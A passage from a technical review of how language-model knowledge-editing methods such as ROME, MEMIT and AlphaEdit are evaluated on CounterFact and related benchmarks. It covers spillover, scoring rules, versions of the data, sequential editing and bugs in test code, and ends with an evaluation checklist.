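| MEMIT | 0.92 | 9.9 |

ROME has the highest NKL on CounterFact+ for every model. The added sentence raises ROME's NKL about fivefold on GPT-J and more than twentyfold on GPT-2 XL, but changes FT-L's much less. But on GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's NKL is slightly better than FT-L's (9.0 against 9.5), and their 99% confidence intervals don't overlap. FT-L still has the better NS on that model (0.38 against 0.32), so it seems to disturb the distribution about as much as MEMIT does while favoring the new object less.

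These values can't be what the formula gives. On CounterFact+, unedited GPT-J gives the true object an average lead of 0.11 over the new one, and after a ROME edit the average lead is −0.12. The lead has shifted by 0.23, so the probabilities of those two tokens alone must have changed by at least 0.23 in total, on average. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a lower limit on the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_w |P(w)-P^*(w)|\Big)^2$$

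The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so the lower limit also holds for the mean over prompts. That limit is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.23)^2 \approx 0.026$ nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The reported value of 0.000018 is less than a thousandth of that.

The likely explanation is that the code averaged over the vocabulary where the formula takes a sum. The evaluation code uses PyTorch, a machine-learning library whose KL function by default divides by the number of elements in the output and so, according to its documentation, does not return the true KL divergence. Multiplying the values by 50,000, about the number of tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary, gives a plausible 0.9 nats for ROME, 0.5 for MEMIT and 0.26 for FT-L. For comparison, Liu and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.43 after their 2,000 MEMIT edits, without any added sentence.

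If this explanation is right, every value for a given model is too small by the same factor, so the ranking of methods doesn't change. Implementing the printed formula should give values tens of thousands of times larger than the published ones.

### Why mentioning the subject does so much damage

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, looked for the cause inside the model. They began with a near-replication on 1,683 facts, drawn equally from CounterFact and a second set of false facts based on Wikidata. They used GPT-4 to filter out test prompts that the edit might reasonably affect. Unedited GPT-J preferred the true object on 62.0% of neighborhood prompts preceded by the edited sentence, and ROME reduced this to 30.4%. The figure for MEMIT is probably 38.0%, as one table lists, which is close to the 0.40 that Hoelscher-Obermaier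 and colleagues found. Two other tables list 30.6%, but that figure and most others in the same rows are identical to the results for a different model, Llama 3. On all 21,919 CounterFact records, ROME lowered the score from 62.7% to 29.4%.

They also tested other facts about the edited subject, which neither CounterFact nor CounterFact+ does. If an edit has moved the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model should still complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with a color. After ROME edits, GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the new object on only 11.9% of such prompts, down from 79.7%. The new object had an average probability of 48.4%, so the model must often have been likely to name a city as the color. These prompts contain neither the edited sentence nor the new object, so the model has nothing to copy, and the test answers the objection about misleading context more directly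 than subtraction can.

Wang and colleagues propose that spillover results from a change in attention, which they call attention drift. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information from them in proportion to those weights. After an edit, some heads give far too much weight to the edited subject's name and too little to the rest of the prompt.

Their first evidence is correlational. The total change in attention weights had a correlation with the probability of the new object of 0.49 on CounterFact+-style prompts and 0.62 on prompts about the subject's other facts. On the CounterFact+-style prompts, the correlation rose to 0.55 when they counted only the most affected head in each layer and only its attention to the last token of the subject's name. How far the edit moved the model's internal state had almost no correlation with these errors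 (0.01). Even a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation, so on this evidence attention drift can't fully explain the errors.

A patching experiment gives stronger support. Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on the test prompts and saved its attention weights, then forced the edited model to use those weights in ten consecutive layers. With the edit still in place, patching the middle and upper layers lowered the new object's probability by 54.0% on CounterFact+-style prompts and raised the true object's by 28.6%. On prompts about the subject's other facts, the new object's probability fell by 89.6%.

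The drift probably comes from how ROME chooses its new value. The optimizer searches for any vector that makes the model produce the new object, and one easy solution is a vector that later attention heads attend to strongly. To test this, Wang and colleagues made 100 edits in GPT-2 XL while preventing the optimizer from using changes in attention weights. For about half of the facts, the edit still worked, and specificity on CounterFact+-style prompts was 40.3%, compared with 16.0% for ordinary ROME. For the rest, specificity also improved, but the success rate on the edit prompt fell from 98.4% to 71.4%.

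In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that ROME and MEMIT edits work through excessive attention. They trained a single mask that sets 10% of the weights in GPT-2 XL's edited layer to zero. The mask reversed 82% of ROME edits that were not used in its training, and the contribution of later attention layers fell sharply. With the mask active during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%. However, the mask also removed the unusually strong signal from the edited layer, and without that signal the later layers would have little to attend to. The results show that many edits depend on the same weights, but they don't isolate attention as the reason. The edits that succeeded without help from attention weights also suggest more than one way to store a new fact.

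### Restraining attention during an edit

Wang and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a fix called Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), which adds a penalty while the optimizer searches for the new value. The penalty applies to a head only if that head attends to the subject's last token more strongly than any head in the same layer did before the edit. It pushes the head's attention weights back toward their original distribution. Applying the penalty to every head worked less well than applying it selectively.

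The table shows how often each model preferred the true object on CounterFact+-style prompts, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | ROME + SADR | MEMIT | MEMIT + SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 56.0 | 47.1 | 50.5 | 32.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 | 38.0 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 30.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 62.6 | 55.7 | 59.5 | 35.8 | 55.4 |
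| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 | 16.2 | 18.5 |

For ROME on GPT-J, SADR recovers about 60% of the loss. It helps less with the subject's other facts, raising the score from 11.9% to 27.8%, compared with 79.7% for the unedited model.

Wang and colleagues describe the loss in edit performance as minimal, and the pairwise scores support this. ROME's efficacy on GPT-J barely changes, and its Paraphrase Score falls from 99.6 to 96.4. But the average probability of the new object on paraphrases falls from 76.9% to 53.7%. The new object usually remains more probable than the old one, but by a much smaller margin. Some of the gain in specificity therefore comes from a weaker edit, as it may for FT-L.

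### Limits of the test

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues designed CounterFact+ after inspecting individual failures by hand, which they acknowledge is slow and doesn't scale. They did not test making several edits at once, which is the main use of MEMIT, or changing a model in other ways, such as removing parameters. They also leave open how well the test would work for dialogue, where a user may mention the edited subject many turns before asking about something else.

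Results on their three models tentatively suggested that specificity after editing improves with model size, although the larger models also scored better before any edit. Wang and colleagues' results on five models don't support a simple trend. ROME lowers the score of GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five, by 49.5 points, but lowers that of the much smaller Llama 3 by only 12.0. The ranking of methods also varies between models. MEMIT does better than ROME on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but clearly worse on all three Llama-type models, so a CounterFact+ result for one model family is weak evidence about another.

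## Choosing a scoring rule, a version of the data and further tests

Two teams can test the same editing method on CounterFact and get very different results without either making a mistake. They may define success differently, use different records, or make one edit where the other makes thousands.

### The scoring rule

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, scored the same edits with three different rules. They drew 2,048 CounterFact records at random, made the edits in batches of 16, and compared MEMIT with three other editors. These were in-context editing, which puts the new facts in front of every prompt and leaves the weights unchanged; a retrieval version, which adds only the four facts closest to the prompt; and LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights.

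Pairwise scoring works as in the original benchmark. The top-prediction rule gives full credit when every token of the answer is the model's most probable next token, and partial credit when only some are. Under the generation rule, the model generates 20 tokens and the evaluator searches them for the answer.

| GPT-J, batches of 16 | Pairwise | Top prediction | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
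| Unedited | 0.614 | 0.095 | 0.200 |
| MEMIT | 0.866 | 0.312 | 0.462 |
| In-context | 0.794 | 0.391 | 0.511 |
| Retrieval | 0.800 | 0.365 | 0.505 |
| LoRA | 0.688 | 0.356 | 0.442 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors under pairwise scoring, last under the top-prediction rule and third on generated text. It has the same three ranks on GPT-2 XL. A paper that reports only pairwise scores could therefore recommend MEMIT to someone who would get better answers by putting the facts in the prompt.

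These accuracies seem to mix generalization with specificity, since the sample record that Pohl and colleagues print has both paraphrase and neighborhood prompts among its test cases. That would explain how an unedited model scores 0.614. It may also explain part of MEMIT's pairwise lead, because in-context editing puts the edited facts before the neighborhood prompts. CounterFact+ does the same, and this causes errors even in unedited models.

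Searching generated text for the expected answer is closer to ordinary use, but it can produce false matches. When asked where Alcide De Gasperi worked, one edited model named the Italian Parliament and later wrote that he was born in Rome. The search counted this as a success because "Rome" was the expected answer. Such false matches became more common beyond about 30 tokens. At 24 tokens, the search agreed with human raters on 91.7% of the CounterFact answers they checked, and a 32-billion-parameter model acting as judge agreed on 95.5%. A 7-billion-parameter judge agreed on only 64.7%, so a small judge can be worse than a plain search.

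Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits under ordinary question-answering conditions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard collections, and used editing to correct a model's wrong answers. Six editing methods fixed an average of 38.5% of these errors in Llama-2-7b-chat, whereas earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%.

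They also applied both kinds of scoring to CounterFact to find out whether the questions or the scoring caused the gap. The usual method in the toolkits they examined is teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before checking the next one, and stops at the length of the correct answer. In the realistic method, the model gets an instruction and generates its own answer, including where it ends, and another model judges the result. Average success on the edit prompts fell from 96.5% with teacher forcing to 55.7% with the realistic method.

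Individual methods differed widely from that average. On Llama-3-8B, ROME fell from 99.9% to 87.7% and MEMIT from 99.8% to 88.2%, but GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook, fell from 100% to 0.8%. The drop also doesn't measure how much CounterFact's own scores overstate editing success, because CounterFact uses pairwise scoring rather than teacher forcing.

Results for paraphrases allow a rougher comparison with pairwise scores. The ROME variant in these tests was R-ROME, which corrects an inconsistency in how the original code computes keys. For R-ROME on Llama 3 8B, *STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a Paraphrase Score of 98.4, while realistic scoring gives 49.1%. The two studies used different records, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 points.

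Much of the loss under realistic scoring comes from what the model writes after the answer. On 3,000 QAEdit questions without an instruction, ROME's success rate was 95.4% when the evaluator cut the text at the length of the correct answer and 47.8% when generation ran until the model stopped on its own. One model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added an end time of noon on April 2nd. Some of this loss probably occurs because base models tend to keep writing, not because the edit damaged the model.

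Specificity also has two competing definitions. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts an unrelated fact as preserved if the edit leaves the model's answer unchanged, even if that answer was wrong. An unedited model scores 100 by this definition, but unedited GPT-J scores about 83 under pairwise scoring, so readers can quickly identify the rule from the unedited row of a results table. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) describes specificity as the share of unchanged predictions, but its unedited GPT-J scores 83.4, so it must have used the pairwise rule.

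### The version of the data

The name CounterFact covers several sets of records.

| Version | Records | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| `counterfact.json` | 21,919 | One edit at a time |
| `multi_counterfact.json` | Somewhat fewer | Many edits in one model |
| AKEW subset | 975 | Edits supplied as prose as well as triples |
| Subset by Yao and colleagues | 1,031 | Questions that need a further step of reasoning |

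The Bau Lab download page describes the first two files identically, as "The CounterFact data set". The second is smaller (41 MB against 43 MB), which fits the removal of conflicting records for mass edits. Thousands of edits drawn from the first file would include some that contradict each other, and the editing method would be penalized for failing to satisfy both.

AKEW, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2024), gives each edit in three forms: a clean triple, a passage of prose, and triples extracted from such a passage. ROME and MEMIT need a prompt and a target answer, so they can't use the prose directly.

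The last version is easy to confuse with CounterFact+. Yao and colleagues added questions whose answers should change because of the edit, and they call success on these questions portability. In an example from their zsRE set, an edit changes where Watts Humphrey studied from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The new question is which city he lived in as a student, and the answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor.

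Jeong and colleagues call the CounterFact part of this dataset CounterFactPlus, and Atri, Alaa and Hartvigsen (2025), in *Lifelong Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory*, call it CounterFact+. It is different from the CounterFact+ test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, which puts the edited fact before a neighborhood prompt. The two tests can produce similar numbers with different meanings. ROME on GPT-J has a Neighborhood Score of 0.33 on the test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, which means that the edit affected too many other facts. Its portability score in the results of Jeong and colleagues is 32.4, which means that the edit affected too few.

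The score's name usually shows which dataset a paper uses. "Portability" or "Port+" indicates the reasoning questions, and a Neighborhood Score or KL divergence measured with the edit stated first indicates the spillover test. A total of 1,031 records or slightly fewer also suggests the reasoning set. Jeong and colleagues kept 816 of these records for GPT-J and 937 for Llama 3, because their method needs enough facts that the model already knows, so they did not test the two models on the same set of records.

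The citation is a weaker clue because Yao and colleagues also ran a spillover test with the edit stated first, called Distract Neighbor, and cited Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues for the idea.

### The number of edits

A method can make a thousand edits in one batch or in sequence, keeping each change when it makes the next. Sequential editing is harder and closer to how corrections arrive in practice.

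Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME to CounterFact facts one after another, using four random samples of 1,000. Efficacy stayed close to 100% until it suddenly began to fall, after as few as 100 edits in one sample and as many as 1,000 in another. Well before that, the Neighborhood Score was declining and the model was slowly losing earlier edits. A single disabling edit then ruined the model. Such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did.

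Later work by Gupta and others traced the disabling edits to the inconsistency that R-ROME corrects. But the correction did not make long sequences of edits safe. After 1,000 sequential QAEdit edits, models edited with R-ROME answered only 0.1% of the edited questions correctly under the realistic scoring of Yang, Sun and colleagues. Models edited with FT-M, a fine-tuning method, answered 40.5% correctly but kept fewer than a tenth of their original answers to unrelated questions.

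AlphaEdit is a more recent attempt to solve this problem. It collects keys $K_0$ that represent knowledge to be preserved and computes a matrix $P$ that removes the directions those keys use, so that $PK_0 \approx 0$. It then restricts the weight change to the form $\Delta P$, which gives

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 \approx WK_0$$

In principle, the layer then returns almost the same values for the preserved keys, no matter how large the edit is. Suresh and Hariharan tested this with 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

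| Model | ES | PS | NS | NS before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 96.1 | 75.7 | 83.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 94.6 | 66.1 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 90.9 | 66.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.7 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8 | 88.8 | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 48.9 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3 | 48.2 | 55.2 | 86.1 |

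The first three rows closely match the original AlphaEdit results. The edits reliably insert the new facts in six of the eight models, but the score on neighboring facts falls by anywhere from 4 points on Qwen2.5 to 25 on Llama 3.2 1B, so preserving the sampled keys evidently doesn't protect every neighbor.

Suresh and Hariharan tested four models with 5,000 edits, and all four scored close to 50 on all three measures, which under pairwise scoring is a sign of collapse. But after 10,000 edits, GPT-J's efficacy was back up to 97.8%. They could not tell whether the model had recovered or the evaluation had gone wrong. The method has no obvious way to repair a collapsed model, so the experiment should be rerun before anyone relies on this result.

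The projection may also not be what makes AlphaEdit work. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that $P$ is almost an identity matrix at its default setting, so it removes very little. Switching it off barely changed the scores on Llama 3, whereas weakening the general penalty on large weight changes made performance collapse. The paper's comparison also shows how much the editing schedule matters. MEMIT scored 48.0, 47.6 and 52.5 on efficacy, generalization and specificity after sequential edits to Llama 3, although it had handled 10,000 facts well in a single batch on GPT-J.

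### Errors in the test code

EasyEdit, a widely used toolkit, has an edit function that restores the original weights before it returns if `sequential_edit=False`. Any text generated afterwards comes from the unedited model, so the editor appears to have no efficacy and perfect specificity. Singh, who discovered this problem and describes it in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), solved it by setting the option to `True`, saving the original weights separately, and restoring them only after scoring.

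EasyEdit's own success measure can also be misleading. It counted 141 of 147 edits as successful for WISE, a method that keeps edits in a side memory. When Singh searched the generated answers, only two thirds contained the new object.

Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the text-generation code released with AlphaEdit. The code appears to mishandle batches of prompts with different lengths. With this code, unedited GPT-J had a reference score of 14.9, about half the 29.8 that Meng and colleagues reported, and a generation entropy of 515 instead of 622. Replacing the code brought the unedited model's reference score closer to normal, but text from the edited models remained incoherent. It is still unresolved whether AlphaEdit damages generation or the code has another fault.

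Tokenizers cause similar problems. Gemma 2's tokenizer added a start marker to each answer, so the program read probabilities at the wrong position. Correcting this raised the scores, but AlphaEdit still performed badly. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a normalization step after Gemma's MLP, which rescales the edited output.

They attribute the failure on Phi-3 to the way that model combines several weight matrices into one. But that can't explain why Phi-3 scored close to chance before any editing, with an NS of 54.5. A tokenizer or scoring fault seems more likely, so the Phi-3 row is weak evidence for or against AlphaEdit.

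Method names also need checking. Yao and colleagues use the name FT-L for fine-tuning without the usual cap on weight changes, and their version preserves only 1.0% of unrelated answers on GPT-J.

### Knowing when an edit does not apply

Singh's main result concerns methods that store edits outside the model and must decide, for each query, whether a stored edit applies. Singh took 1,689 queries from AKEW's three datasets and tried every available action on each: reciting the stored answer, reasoning from retrieved evidence, and ignoring the edits. A perfect chooser, which picked an action that worked whenever there was one, got 78.74% right. A fixed rule that recited the answer where possible and otherwise reasoned from the evidence got the same score.

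The correct answer to every query was the post-edit one, so ignoring the edits was never the only correct action. A method therefore couldn't score higher by recognizing that an edit was irrelevant. When Singh deleted the relevant edit from storage for half of the queries, the perfect chooser gained a lead of 4.2 percentage points.

Singh applies this conclusion to current counterfactual benchmarks in general, but it is too broad for the full CounterFact. A method that answered "English" for Montesquieu would lose points on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. The criticism holds for any evaluation that drops those prompts and keeps only questions about edited facts.

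### Facts that should change too

RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues (2023), tests whether an edit's logical consequences follow, which neither CounterFact nor the spillover test built on it does. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify him as the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Other prompts test whether unrelated facts about the same subject stay the same. Cohen and colleagues found that methods that rewrite weights often failed to make these further changes, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

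Singh's comparison on 100 edits points the same way for newer methods. The table gives the share of correct answers, in percent.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Consequences of the edit | Facts that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.3 | 37.2 |
| ROME | 16.5 | 10.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.6 | 9.3 |
| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 45.3 | 40.8 |

ROME and AlphaEdit got a few more consequences of the edits right than the unedited model did, but they lost most of the facts that should have stayed the same. Combining the two columns can hide this loss. When Pohl and colleagues searched generated text for the answers, unedited GPT-J scored 0.543 on RippleEdits, higher than any editor, because a model can pass many of the prompts by not changing.

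### What papers report in 2026

Recent papers still rely mainly on the original CounterFact measures. Suresh and Hariharan report efficacy, generalization, specificity, fluency and consistency, and add tests of reading comprehension, common sense and safety refusals. *FisherEdit* reports efficacy, generalization, specificity and the arithmetic mean of the three. GRACE's arithmetic mean on Llama 3 is 42.0, while its harmonic mean would be 31.0.

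*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses all five measures and adds one for wider side effects. They add random noise to the model's internal representation of a prompt and compare the model's final state before and after editing. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit scored only 67.7 out of 100 for similarity, barely above MEMIT's 65.3. This measure covers more than a fixed list of neighbors can, but a noisy prompt doesn't correspond to an actual sentence, so a low score doesn't show that any particular answer has changed.

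The main results of these three papers and Singh's don't include a test whose prompts begin by stating the edit, so their specificity scores don't rule out the spillover that CounterFact+ detects.

### A checklist for running or judging an evaluation

1. **Score the unedited model first.** Its scores should be close to the published ones for the same model, such as an NS of about 83 for GPT-J. Large departures suggest a fault in the code or a different scoring rule.
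2. **Confirm which weights are in use.** Check that they differ from the original during scoring and match it again after a reset.
3. **Name the data file, the number of records and any filtering.** For "CounterFact+", say which of the two tests it is.
4. **Give the number of edits, the batch size and when the weights were restored.** In a sequence, retest early edits at the end.
5. **Report ES, PS and NS separately,** with the unedited scores beside them. If there is an overall score, use the harmonic mean.
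6. **Add a generated-answer test** of 20 to 30 tokens, and check a sample by hand.
7. **Repeat the neighborhood prompts with the edit stated first,** on both the edited and the unedited model.
8. **Test the subject's other facts and the edit's consequences,** and keep the two results apart.
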